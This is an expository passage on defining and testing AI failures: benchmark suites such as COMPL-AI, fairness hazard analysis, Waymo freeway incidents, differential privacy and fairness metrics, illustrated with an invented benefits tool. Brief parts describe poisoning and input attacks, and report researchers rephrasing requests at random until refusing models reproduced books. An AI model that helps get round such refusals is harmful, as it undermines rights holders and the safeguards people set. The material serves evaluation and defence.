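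The good failure statement counts open files because an average based only on closed files can be misleading. Suppose the benefits manager reports the average wait for all files closed in a month. The caseworkers close 125 files after an average of 8 working days, well below the limit of 15. Another 40 files, all with missing documents, stay open and are left out of the average, so the office passes while 40 households go without money. If the caseworkers then close all 40 after 60 working days each, together with 85 simple files at 8 days, that month's average rises to about 25 days. The office appears to fail in the month it closes the delayed files, which gives the caseworkers a reason to leave difficult files open.

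An analyst can check a proxy by asking whether it covers the whole value or only the convenient part, and whether it agrees with independent evidence, such as what welfare advisers hear from their clients. The analyst can also ask how people will behave once they know about the measure. The most practical check is to create a breach deliberately and see whether the measure changes. Here the manager could leave a test file open for 60 days and would see no change in the average.

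### COMPL-AI: from principles to benchmarks

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) is a large attempt to turn legal requirements into measurements. It starts with six ethical principles in the EU AI Act, which come from the 2019 guidelines. It leaves out the seventh, accountability, which the Act names but does not define. It derives eighteen technical requirements for large language models from the Act's articles and links twelve of them to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

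| Principle | Requirements with benchmarks | Requirements without |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability; cyberattack resilience | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data suitability; no copyright infringement; user privacy protection | None |
| Transparency | Capabilities, performance and limitations; interpretability; disclosure of AI presence; traceability | Explainability; summary of risks; summary of evaluations; general description |
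| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias; absence of discrimination | None |
| Social and environmental wellbeing | Harmful content and toxicity | Environmental impact |

Four of the six requirements without benchmarks ask for information. The suite compiles the results of its other tests for the two summaries. It provides a form for the general description and environmental impact, and estimates the energy used in training from the number of chips, their power draw and the training time. The other two requirements, corrigibility and explainability, are harder. Corrigibility, here meaning how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome, has no clear technical definition and depends heavily on the rest of the system. Guldimann and colleagues found no rigorous way to measure explainability, and they consider language models' explanations of their own answers too unreliable.

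Guldimann and colleagues derive no technical requirement for the model from human oversight, because they treat it as a demand on society and on the whole system. That is consistent with their decision to test models in isolation, but it means that human oversight and accountability, the two requirements that depend most on duties and powers, are excluded before testing starts.

Twelve models received scores on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.68 for fairness and between 0.99 and 1.00 for privacy. Judging by these scores, the models treat people unequally but protect their privacy almost perfectly.

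The second conclusion doesn't follow. In the user privacy test, the tester gives the model some context, such as a person's name, and checks whether it completes a private detail, such as an email address. Guldimann and colleagues had no access to most models' training data, so they used a public text collection instead. Every model got a perfect score of 1, which they attribute to current benchmarks being unable to detect memorised data in any model. The test also doesn't cover what happens to personal information that users type in.

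A uniform result can be meaningful when the criterion is clear. All twelve models scored 0 on traceability because none came with a built-in watermark to identify its text as machine-made.

Guldimann and colleagues measure interpretability by calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, though they acknowledge that this misses some aspects of interpretability. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them are correct. A caseworker who knows the model is well calibrated can judge how far to trust a flag, but still doesn't know why the model flagged a particular form.

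### COMPL-AI's current results

Today's leading models have no comparable scores. LatticeFlow added benchmarks to its public leaderboard, *compl-ai-board* (2024), on 2 December 2024 and then left it unchanged for at least nine months. INSAIT, one of the institutes behind the framework, later evaluated smaller versions of DeepSeek's models and found them good at limiting toxic content but weak on cybersecurity and bias.

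ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI are rebuilding the *COMPL-AI* suite, partly because some of the old benchmarks are too easy for frontier models. They warn in the repository that scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable, even on the same benchmark. The new list has benchmarks under nine headings, and none of them covers privacy, copyright, training data or watermarks.

The newest scores that use COMPL-AI's requirements come from a different tool, a dashboard that the bank BNP Paribas uses to review language models before deployment. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes the dashboard and reports results for four small open models on five of the twelve measurable requirements.

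| Requirement | Scores of the four models | What the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 1.000 for all | A simpler fallback check, because the set-up did not provide the probabilities that the proper test needs |
| Cyberattack resilience | 0.250 to 0.500 | Hostile prompts |
| Privacy | 0.728 for all | A scan of 230 artificial bank documents |
| Capabilities | 0.700 to 0.800 | Passes and fails on five benchmarks |
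| Toxicity | 0.596 to 0.750 | Prompts that may lead to toxic or false answers |

The robustness score is the same for every model because of the fallback check, and the privacy scan doesn't involve the model at all. But each score makes up 20% of an overall "Trust Factor", alongside cyberattack resilience at 35% and toxicity at 25%. Together, the robustness and privacy scores give every model 34.6 points out of 100. The totals range from 58.9 to 67.0, so more than half of each total comes from scores that could not differ between models.

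Quériaux and colleagues report both constants, mark the fallback in the dashboard, and call the total a navigational summary rather than a verdict. They also admit that a reviewer who looks only at the gauge would miss the problem.

They add a measurement of their own for environmental impact, the electricity used by each evaluation, which was 0.0169 kilowatt-hours for Llama 3.1 8B. But the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to report the model's energy consumption, and the evaluation is a tiny part of that. As Quériaux and colleagues say, a bank that downloads a model may have no way to find out how much energy its training took.

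VERA's approach to the other five unmeasured requirements is more sensible than leaving their cells blank. Named reviewers assess explainability and corrigibility against a rubric, and staff fill in forms for the three documents. The dashboard labels all five as attestations so that nobody mistakes them for measurements.

LARA, a separate test that IT Brief UK reported on in 2026, does include human oversight. It puts models in ten scenarios based on EU data protection law and the AI Act. Even the best model chose an unlawful action in 46% of cases. But the test examines outputs, so a model that behaved lawfully in all ten scenarios could still be used in an office where nobody has the authority to overrule it.

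### Fairness Hazard Analysis and intended unfairness

Model benchmarks also miss unfairness that arises when people and software interact. In *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues adapt a hazard analysis from safety engineering to look for it. Analysts first diagram the whole process. For each person or program in it, they ask what could go wrong from each of eight known causes of unfairness, such as old data or people's own assumptions. They then rate the impact and likelihood of each hazard, plan changes to the process and repeat the analysis.

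The paper's example is a hiring process in which one program extracts data from CVs, an AI system ranks the candidates, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The recruiter may override the ranking. Three of the paper's authors acted as analysts and found eight hazards.

| Step | Hazard | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | A career break for maternity leave counts as less experience | High |
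| Data extraction | The program does not recognise foreign degrees | High |
| Data extraction | Job advertisements contain terms such as "young and dynamic" | Medium to high |
| AI ranking | Past hires were mostly men, so typically male CVs score higher | High |
| AI ranking | Candidates from higher-ranked universities score higher | None |
| AI ranking | The recruiter sees no reasons for the scores | Medium to high |
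| Recruiter | The recruiter interviews only the top-ranked candidates | High |
| Recruiter | The recruiter rates candidates with foreign-sounding names lower | High |

Testing only the ranking model would miss at least the two hazards that lie with the recruiter. To address these, the analysts add a second recruiter, who reviews the shortlist independently, and a discussion when the two disagree. Their remedy for the missing reasons is weaker, because they instruct the AI system to document why it ranked each candidate as it did, and Guldimann and colleagues consider this kind of explanation unreliable. A tester who checked only that a reason was present would pass an unreliable explanation.

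The analysts expected the preference for prestigious universities to occur often, but rated its impact as "none" because the employer intended it. On their scale, "none" covers differences in treatment that are intentional or justified. They therefore planned no change.

This has some merit, because hiring means preferring some candidates to others, and a method that treated every preference as a hazard would be useless. Broccia and colleagues also keep the preference in the table, so that others can see it and object.

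But an intentional preference is not necessarily justified. To justify preferring graduates of certain universities, the employer would need evidence that they do the job better, and an answer to the candidates who never had a realistic chance of attending. It is also odd that the table assigns a high risk when the program fails to recognise a foreign degree, but no risk when it recognises the degree and marks the candidate down because the university ranks low, since the candidate may miss the interview either way.

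Broccia and colleagues then presented the method to twelve academics across two focus groups. Participants asked that each analysis define fairness explicitly and clearly distinguish acceptable from unacceptable bias. One said the university preference might be an intended bias. Another said, "We're all biased about what counts as bias!" One also pointed out that recruiters and candidates face different risks, so analysts should weigh the impact on each separately.

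*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) suggests asking how people reach agreement about a technology, whom they include, and what happens when the original definition of the problem proves inadequate. In Fairness Hazard Analysis, the analysts agree among themselves and need not consult rejected candidates at any step. They revisit the result when the process changes or new evidence appears.

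The table would be more useful if the analysts rated the impact on each affected group without considering anyone's intentions, then recorded in a separate column who accepts that impact and why. They might then rate the university preference as having a moderate impact on some candidates and record the employer's reason for accepting it, which others could challenge.

The same change would matter for the benefits tool. Suppose the city council asks the supplier to give extra weight to a recent change of address, because mistakes about rent are more common after a move. Tenants who move often would have their payments stopped more often. On the original scale, the impact would be "none", because the council intended it. With the extra column, the analysts would have to rate how the stopped payments affect those tenants, and the council would have to give its reason under its own name. The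 council should not be the only judge of whether that reason is good enough, although who may accept such a limit is partly a legal question.

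## Robustness, safety and privacy failures

Failures of robustness, safety and privacy are usually easier to count than failures in the other families. A tester can count the faulty applications that a tool misses, the cars that enter a closed lane, or the training records that a model repeats word for word. Kowald and colleagues similarly distinguish technical requirements such as robustness, for which established metrics work, from requirements centred on people, which also need ethical, legal and cultural judgement. Counting technical failures still requires judgement, though, because someone must first decide which inputs a system should cope with and how bad each outcome is. People may also disagree about whether a privacy failure has occurred at all.

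### Robustness

Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, call a system robust if it can handle runtime faults, bad inputs and unfamiliar data. No system can handle every such case, so a failure statement about robustness needs an operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs and conditions for which the claim should hold. Pan and colleagues add that evidence for such a claim is valid only while those conditions stay much the same.

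| Failure mode | Test | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted inputs | Check random samples from before and after the change | Whether the new inputs belong to the operating envelope |
| Small perturbations | Change details that should not matter and count the changed outputs | Which details should not matter |
| Deliberate attack | Let testers try to cause a wrong output and report how often they succeed | How much access and effort to allow them |
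| Miscalibration | Compare the scores with the share of cases that have the problem | How large a gap is acceptable for this use |
| Inconsistency | Repeat the same task several times | When two different outputs count as the same |

Suppose the city introduces a new application form, and the tool's detection rate drops from 60% to 45%. If applicants still make 1,200 errors a year, the tool now finds 540 of them instead of 720, and missed errors rise from 480 to 660. If it still flags 10% of correct applications, total flags fall from 1,600 to 1,420.

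This looks like good news to the benefits manager, because monthly flags fall from about 133 to 118 and the caseworkers, who can check 1,500 files a year, start to catch up with their queue. The one warning sign in their records is that precision falls from 45% to 38%, but it would also fall if the new form were clearer and applicants made fewer mistakes. To find out which explanation is right, the caseworkers have to check a random sample of unflagged applications. If the tool has got worse, the share of these with errors will have risen from 5.7% to 7.7%, a difference that only a fairly large sample can reveal.

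It would take less work to test the new form before launch, by entering the same few hundred old applications on both forms and comparing the flags. Pan and colleagues list errors on "sentinel cases", fixed cases that a team runs repeatedly, as one signal of drift. Sentinel cases stored in the old format would not reveal this problem, because the model has not changed and would score them as before.

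The city loses the same amount of money whoever is at fault, but whether the tool has failed depends on the envelope. If the supplier promised 60% detection on any form the city might use, the tool has failed to meet that promise. If the promise covered only the old form, the tool still does what the supplier claimed, and the failure lies with the city for using it outside its envelope.

For **small perturbations**, the tester makes changes that should not matter, such as writing "St." for "Street" or listing the children in a different order, and counts how many flags appear or disappear. A limit of zero would be unrealistic, because a tool with a threshold will usually have some applications just below it, but 1% of applications might be reasonable. Listing the changes that should not matter is harder than setting the limit, because even one euro of extra income can take a household over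 a legal limit.

Li and colleagues describe a more exact measure, the smallest change to an input that misleads the model. If a tester lowers the rent on a flagged application by 40 euros and the flag disappears, the smallest change that works is 40 euros or less. For some models, a mathematical proof can also give a lower bound, for example that no change under 5 euros will remove the flag. The smallest change then lies somewhere between 5 and 40 euros. A supplier who reports only the 40 euros is giving the most favourable figure that the evidence allows.

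In a **deliberate attack**, unlike a perturbation, somebody is looking for a weak spot. Li and colleagues distinguish attacks at decision time, which alter the input, from poisoning, which plants examples in the training data so that the model later reacts wrongly to certain patterns. Attackers can also query a model to learn how it works, which makes the other attacks easier. In a decision-time attack on the benefits tool, applicants might follow a forum post's advice to split a false rent across two fields so that it attracts less attention. Poisoning through the caseworkers' decisions isn't possible yet, but it would become possible if the supplier began to retrain the model on them.

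The usual measure is the attack success rate. If testers disguise 100 faulty applications that the tool would otherwise flag, and 30 get past it, the rate is 30%. Testers should use only methods available to a real attacker. As Li and colleagues point out, anyone can wear patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system, but few people can edit the image in the system's memory. Similarly, an applicant controls what goes on the form but not how the import routine processes it. A dishonest employee might control both, so the office has to decide whether to test for attacks by employees.

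A low attack success rate applies only to the attacks that the testers tried. Li and colleagues report that some research finds that training a model to withstand attacks makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

**Miscalibration** means the tool's scores are higher or lower than the share of applications that contain an error. Suppose the 1,600 flagged applications have an average score of 70. If the tool were well calibrated, about 1,120 would contain an error, but the caseworkers find errors in only 720, or 45%. The tool is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

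Pan and colleagues separate calibration from discrimination, used here in the statistical sense of giving higher scores to the cases that have the problem. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the discrimination, because the applications would stay in the same order. If the office uses the scores only to pick the 1,600 riskiest applications, miscalibration does little damage. It becomes dangerous when a caseworker reads "70" as a 70% chance of an error and keeps searching the file until she finds something. That would also make the test less reliable, because it treats the caseworkers' findings as the truth. Caseworkers should therefore check some files without seeing the score.

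**Inconsistency** is hardly a problem for the benefits model, which gives the same form the same score until the next update. A language model that summarises files can produce a different summary of the same file each time. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often a system succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. An attempt counts as a success only if the system also avoids side effects, such as changing a record it should only have read.

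Suppose a model summarises a file correctly in 95% of attempts. If every file carries the same 5% risk on each attempt, the model gets all five of five attempts right for only 77% of files. If it always fails on the same 5% of files, it gets all five right for 95%. In the first case, the office could address the errors by running the model several times and comparing the summaries. In the second, the repeated summaries would agree but be wrong, so the team would have to find out what those files have in common. The tester also needs a list of facts that every summary must contain, because two summaries can differ in wording and still agree.

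Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it can't support an answer and abstains or passes the case to a person. This is sensible, but a system that passed every case to a person would never fail. A report should therefore give the share of cases that the system abstains on or passes on next to the error rate. If the benefits tool sends its doubtful applications to caseworkers who already fall 100 files behind each year, it will produce fewer wrong outputs, but applicants will wait longer for a payment.

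### Safety

A reliable system does what it should nearly every time. Whether it is safe depends on what happens to people when it works and when it fails. The benefits tool could run for years without a fault and flag exactly the applications its threshold requires, but each flag stops a payment, and 880 of the payments stopped each year belong to households that filled in the form correctly. A tool that broke down every Monday would be much less reliable. If the office kept paying while it was down, the breakdowns would let some errors through and cost the city money, but no household would be unable to pay rent because of them.

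Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is another example of how a system can have a good average and still not be safe. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% below the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, found a reduction of 81% over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

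On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports no injuries or collisions. The California Department of Motor Vehicles still barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had faced a similar situation before, according to the report it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety agency (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

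| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times in all |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software on all its driverless cars and resumes freeway rides on the 25th |
| 5 November | Three cars enter the closure south of San Francisco |
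| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic |
| 11 November | The Department of Motor Vehicles restricts Waymo's permit |

The low crash rate is consistent with the ban. Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a meaningful result. Even with freeways included, the three entries would have added a few miles and no crashes, lowering the rate very slightly. The rate counts only what STPA calls losses, such as an injured road worker, and not hazards, such as a car driving in a closed lane.

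Hazard counts can also mislead if they ignore miles driven or clustering. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. The companies ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly when the events were assumed to be independent. But the events were clustered, and once the analysis allowed for this, the decline was indistinguishable from no change.

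The closure entries have both problems. Waymo's safety page doesn't list freeway miles separately, or closures that its cars handled correctly, so there is no denominator for a failure rate. The 13 entries in the recall report happened on just three days. When seven cars with the same software drive into roadworks in the same region on the same day, the incidents are closer to one failure than to seven separate ones.

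The order of events supports the ban better than any incident rate does. By 29 June, every driverless car had the software meant to solve the problem, but in November cars drove into a closure again. The department cited "recurrent incursions" that earlier measures had not fixed. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which may be true of their frequency, but a single new entry is enough to cast doubt on a claim that the company has removed the hazard. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo later issued two further recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

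A failure statement for this hazard might read:

*The arrangement fails if any driverless car enters a lane closed for roadworks, on any freeway in its service area, according to the car's logs and the road authority's closure records, and in the judgement of the Department of Motor Vehicles.*

This limit of zero is debatable. People drive into roadworks too, and passengers who can't take a driverless car on the freeway may ride with a human driver instead. If Waymo's advantage on ordinary streets carried over to freeways, a ban could lead to more injuries. Nobody knows yet whether it does, which is a reason to let the cars collect freeway miles with a trained person behind the wheel, as Waymo is doing.

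### Fallback behaviour and severity

A fallback is what a system does when it can't work properly. According to the recall report, the cars entered roadworks because they failed to recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June software improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone.

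Slowing down for roadworks is a sensible fallback, but it requires the car to recognise them, which is the ability that had failed. Two of Waymo's other measures rely less on the car's own perception: better information about planned closures, and more help from remote staff once a car has entered a closure. Emergency closures can't be listed in advance, so the car's ability to recognise them is the only protection until somebody notices the car.

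An analyst can test a fallback by causing the failure on purpose and counting how often the fallback starts in time and how often it ends in a safe state. Pan and colleagues also measure the time needed to detect a failure and to recover from it, and the share of unsafe actions that the system blocks before they affect anything outside it. For the benefits tool, the city could disconnect the import routine for a day, using invented applications. The test would show whether the office's software treats a missing score as a flag, which stops every payment, or as a pass, which lets every payment continue, including those based on errors. The council has to decide which it prefers. For a short breakdown it should probably keep paying, because it can recover an overpayment more easily than a household can get back a lost flat.

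Such choices depend on severity as well as frequency. Pan and colleagues offer a simple formula for the risk R:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The second term is the average severity of the violations that occur, which can hide the most serious cases. Suppose 871 of the 880 wrongly stopped payments cause a delay that the household can absorb, with a severity of 1, and the other 9 lead to an eviction, with a severity of 100. The average severity is only about 2, even though the nine evictions make up just over half of the total harm.

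The figure of 100 is a judgement that no test of the tool can settle. If an eviction is instead 1,000 times as bad as a short delay, the nine cases account for 91% of the harm, and the office should work on almost nothing else. One way to reduce the damage from a poor guess is to set a separate limit for the worst class of outcome, which applies however many mild cases there are.

### Five kinds of privacy failure

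The benefits office holds names, incomes, rents and family details. Some privacy failures would reveal these facts to a stranger, while in others, the city's own offices would misuse them.

| Failure mode | Example from the benefits office | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training data | A language model that drafts letters repeats another applicant's bank details | Plant invented records in the training data and try to extract them |
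| Membership inference | Someone works out that a neighbour's file was in the training data | Have a tester separate people in the data from similar people who are not |
| Inference of sensitive traits | A score reveals that an applicant is probably ill | Compare guesses made with and without the score |
| Use beyond purpose | The city's housing company uses the scores to choose tenants | Compare access and export logs with the permitted uses |
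| Failed deletion | The supplier keeps a file that the office has deleted | Request deletion of an invented record and search for copies |

**Memorised training data** is mainly a problem for models that produce text. The benefits model returns only a number, so it can't reproduce a file. For language models, how much memorised text a test finds depends on how hard the tester tries. The COMPL-AI benchmark gave all twelve of its models a perfect privacy score, but more persistent testers have recovered whole chapters of training text.

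In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models from 2025 the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked them to continue. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers tried many random variations of the request until one worked. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, the share of the book reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures aren't a fair ranking.

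The study shows that a model can store very long texts, and that a refusal to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it. It doesn't show how often models reveal personal data. The internet has many copies of a famous novel, so a model has many chances to memorise it, whereas a benefit file might appear in the training data only once. To find the rate for such files, the supplier could add 100 invented applications with unique account numbers to the training data, then count how many of the numbers a tester can extract from the trained model.

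**Membership inference** means guessing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A tester can do this without the model repeating any of that data, because models are often more accurate or more confident on examples they were trained on than on new ones. With the benefits tool, a correct guess reveals that a household claimed benefits, which it may have told nobody.

A fair test compares two groups that are as alike as possible, for instance 1,000 households from the training data and 1,000 that applied in the same years but whose files the supplier left out. If the second group applied later, the tester might only be detecting the change in rents. The tester should report the true positive rate, which is the share of households in the training data that are correctly identified, at a low false positive rate such as 1%. Average accuracy can be misleading because an attack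 that exposes 50 households with near certainty and guesses blindly about the rest has an average close to chance.

### Differential privacy

A failed attack might only mean that the attacker was not very good. **Differential privacy**, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, instead gives a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn about whether one person's data was included. It works by adding random noise during training or to the results. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results:

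Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including one person's record can raise the probability of any kind of result to at most e^ε times what it would be without that record, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε mean stronger protection.

The limit on membership tests follows directly. Let D contain the household's record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the results that lead the tester to say "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

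true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The table shows what this allows at a false positive rate of 1%, if δ is small enough to ignore.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, a tester who wrongly names 10 of 1,000 non-members can correctly name at most 27 of 1,000 members. At ε = 8, the formula gives a value far above 100%, so it sets no limit. The 99.97% figure comes from applying the same definition to the answer "not a member". ε = 8 therefore guarantees almost no protection. Known attacks may still perform badly against such a model, but that is test evidence rather than a mathematical guarantee. The city can learn very little from a supplier's claim of "differential privacy" unless the supplier also states ε and δ.

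The city should also ask whether the guarantee covers each application or the whole household. If the supplier protects each application with ε = 1 and a household has applied four years in a row, the guarantee for the household weakens to ε = 4, and the highest true positive rate rises from 2.7% to 54.6%.

A membership test can show that a privacy claim is false. If a supplier promises ε = 1 but a tester reaches a true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 1%, and chance can't explain the result, the software doesn't provide the promised protection. A failed attack doesn't confirm the promise, because a better attack might succeed.

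The noise that protects a household's privacy also makes it harder for the model to learn what a faulty application looks like. If stronger privacy reduced detection from 60% to 55%, the tool would miss another 60 errors a year. Privacy protection can also hinder fairness testing, which needs data about which groups people belong to.

### What differential privacy leaves open

Differential privacy doesn't prevent the **inference of sensitive traits** from general patterns. A model might learn from thousands of files that high pharmacy costs and an interrupted income often go together with a long illness. It can then use this pattern to infer the illness of a new applicant who wasn't in the training data. The privacy guarantee still holds, because removing any one person from the training data would barely change the pattern.

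To test whether the score reveals illness, the office can ask a tester to guess whether each applicant is ill from their age, postcode and household size, then guess again with the score included. If the share of correct guesses rises from 60% to 75%, the score reveals something that the other data didn't. Without the first round, the tester would blame the tool for correct guesses that could have been made without the score.

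The office can test for **failed deletion** by submitting an invented application, requesting its deletion through the normal channel, and searching its own database, the backups and the supplier's systems after the deadline. Any copy kept without a stated reason is a failure. The trained model is harder to check because one file's influence is spread across all its parameters. The safest remedy is to retrain the model without the file. Some suppliers may prefer an adjustment that takes less computation and is supposed to have the same effect, and a tester can compare the adjusted model with one retrained from scratch. If a membership test no longer detects the household's data, that is some evidence of deletion, though a better test might still detect it.

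### When nothing leaks

**Use beyond purpose** is the privacy failure that a tester who thinks of privacy as secrecy is most likely to miss. Suppose the benefits office sends its risk scores to the city's housing company, which uses them to choose tenants. The transfer is encrypted, only authorised staff can open the file, and the supplier trained the model with differential privacy (ε = 1). No unauthorised person has learned anything, but an applicant who finds out will probably feel that the city has betrayed a confidence.

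In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that each social setting has its own norms about who may pass on what information to whom, and that a flow of information breaches privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. Her later work describes a flow by five features, and changing any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

| Feature of the flow | Application for benefits | Transfer to the housing company |
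|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The applicant | The applicant |
| Sender | The applicant | The benefits office |
| Recipient | The benefits office | The housing company |
| Type of information | Income, rent and family details | A risk score based on them |
| Terms of the transfer | The applicant supplies it so that the office can decide the claim | The office passes it on without telling the applicant |

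By the same account, a caseworker who sends a complete file to the ombudsman because the applicant has appealed harms nobody's privacy, even though a lot of sensitive information leaves the office. A count of files that leave the office would include this one and miss any misuse that happens entirely within the office.

One difficulty with Nissenbaum's account is that norms can be outdated, unjust or unsettled. If the city has shared files with its housing company for thirty years, the staff may regard this as normal. Nissenbaum favours existing norms by default, but allows a new flow of information to replace them if it serves the purposes of the setting better. The housing company might argue that the scores help it avoid tenants who fall into arrears. A welfare adviser could answer that people will stop applying for help if doing so may cost them a flat, which defeats the purpose of the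 benefit. The adviser has the better case, particularly as 880 of the 1,600 flags are wrong, but measuring the model would not have settled the matter.

Once the city has decided, a tester has something to count again:

*The arrangement fails if anyone receives an applicant's score for any purpose other than deciding that applicant's claim or appeal, at any time after the application, according to the access and export logs and in the judgement of the data protection authority.*

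Logs record who opened a file but seldom why, and they don't capture a caseworker reading a score aloud over the phone. The tester can add a few invented applicants whose email addresses and phone numbers appear nowhere else. If the housing company writes to one of them, the data has spread further than the logs show.

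## Fairness failures

People can agree on every figure about the benefits tool and still disagree about whether it treats group B fairly, partly because "unfair" covers at least six kinds of failure. A test for one kind can miss the others.

| Failure mode | Example from the benefits office | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal error rates | The tool wrongly flags correct applications from one group more often | Check a random sample from each group |
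| Unequal selection | The tool flags a larger share of one group | Count flags by group |
| Worse service | Applicants who need an interpreter wait longer for a decision | Compare waiting times by group |
| Exclusion by design | The online form doesn't work with a screen reader | Have people with different needs try to apply |
| Stereotyped output | A language model that drafts letters assumes a single mother has an undeclared partner | Change only the group in invented files and compare the letters |
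| Unfair procedure | Appeal hearings take place only during working hours | Compare who appeals and who gets a hearing |

The tool's error rates don't capture exclusion, because a blind applicant who can't complete the form is never counted among the 10,000 applications. Worse service can look like a minor technical problem. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, gives the example of exam software that detects darker faces less accurately, so some students have to wait before they can start. In a 2022 interim ruling, the institute held that such poorer performance can lead to unequal treatment on grounds of race.

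Checks can also create a stereotype. If an office checks one group more often, it finds more of that group's errors, and its records then make the group look less honest. Analysts can use Fairness Hazard Analysis to look for such effects in the steps around the tool, but they mostly use statistical measures for the tool's own flags.

### Four measures of fairness

Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. All of them compare how often an algorithm selects members of each group and, where they can, how often it is wrong about them. The table applies the common group measures to the invented tool.

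| Measure | What must be equal between groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applications that the tool flags | 15% | 20% |
| Equalised odds | Share of faulty applications flagged, and share of correct ones flagged | 60% and 10% | 60% and 10% |
| Predictive parity | Precision, the share of flags that are right | 40% | 60% |

The tool satisfies equalised odds but fails predictive parity and demographic parity. Caseworkers will find nothing wrong in 60% of flagged files from group A, compared with 40% from group B, so the failure of predictive parity disadvantages group A. Group B is disadvantaged on demographic parity because its members are flagged more often.

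**Individual fairness** requires that similar people get similar results. Suppose two households have the same income, rent and family size, but one applies on paper, leaves the rent blank and is flagged because of the code 9999. This breaches individual fairness even if the group figures are equal.

To test for such breaches, someone must define "similar". One method treats each application as a point on a graph and measures the distance between points, but someone still has to decide whether a ten-year difference in age counts as much as a 500-euro difference in income. Weerts found that Dutch public bodies hardly use individual measures because these measures are so hard to apply.

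### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with one equation. Take a group of N applications, of which a share p contains an error. If TPR is the share of faulty applications that the tool detects and FPR the share of correct ones that it flags, the tool raises N × p × TPR right flags and N × (1 − p) × FPR wrong ones. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones also follows from the precision, PPV. At a precision of 40%, for example, there are 60 wrong flags for every 40 right ones. Therefore:

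(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, p is 10%, so the false positive rate is 1/9 × 60/40 × 60%, or 10%. For group B, p is 20%, and 1/4 × 40/60 × 60% is also 10%. Because p/(1 − p) is more than twice as large for group B, precision must differ if detection and the false positive rate are the same in both groups. Here it is 40% for group A and 60% for group B.

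Now suppose the city requires equal precision for both groups. It sets precision to 45%, the tool's overall figure, and keeps detection at 60%. The false positive rates become 8.1% for group A and 18.3% for group B. The next table adds a version with equal selection.

| Version of the tool | Flagged, A and B | Correct applications flagged, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 15% and 20% | 10% and 10% | 40% and 60% |
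| Equal precision | 13.3% and 26.7% | 8.1% and 18.3% | 45% and 45% |
| Equal selection | 16% and 16% | 11.1% and 5% | 37.5% and 75% |

All three versions detect 60% of the errors in each group, and each raises 1,600 flags, 880 of them wrong. The benefits manager would therefore see the same monthly totals for all three. But 160 group B households with correct forms lose their payment in the first version, 293 in the second and 80 in the third.

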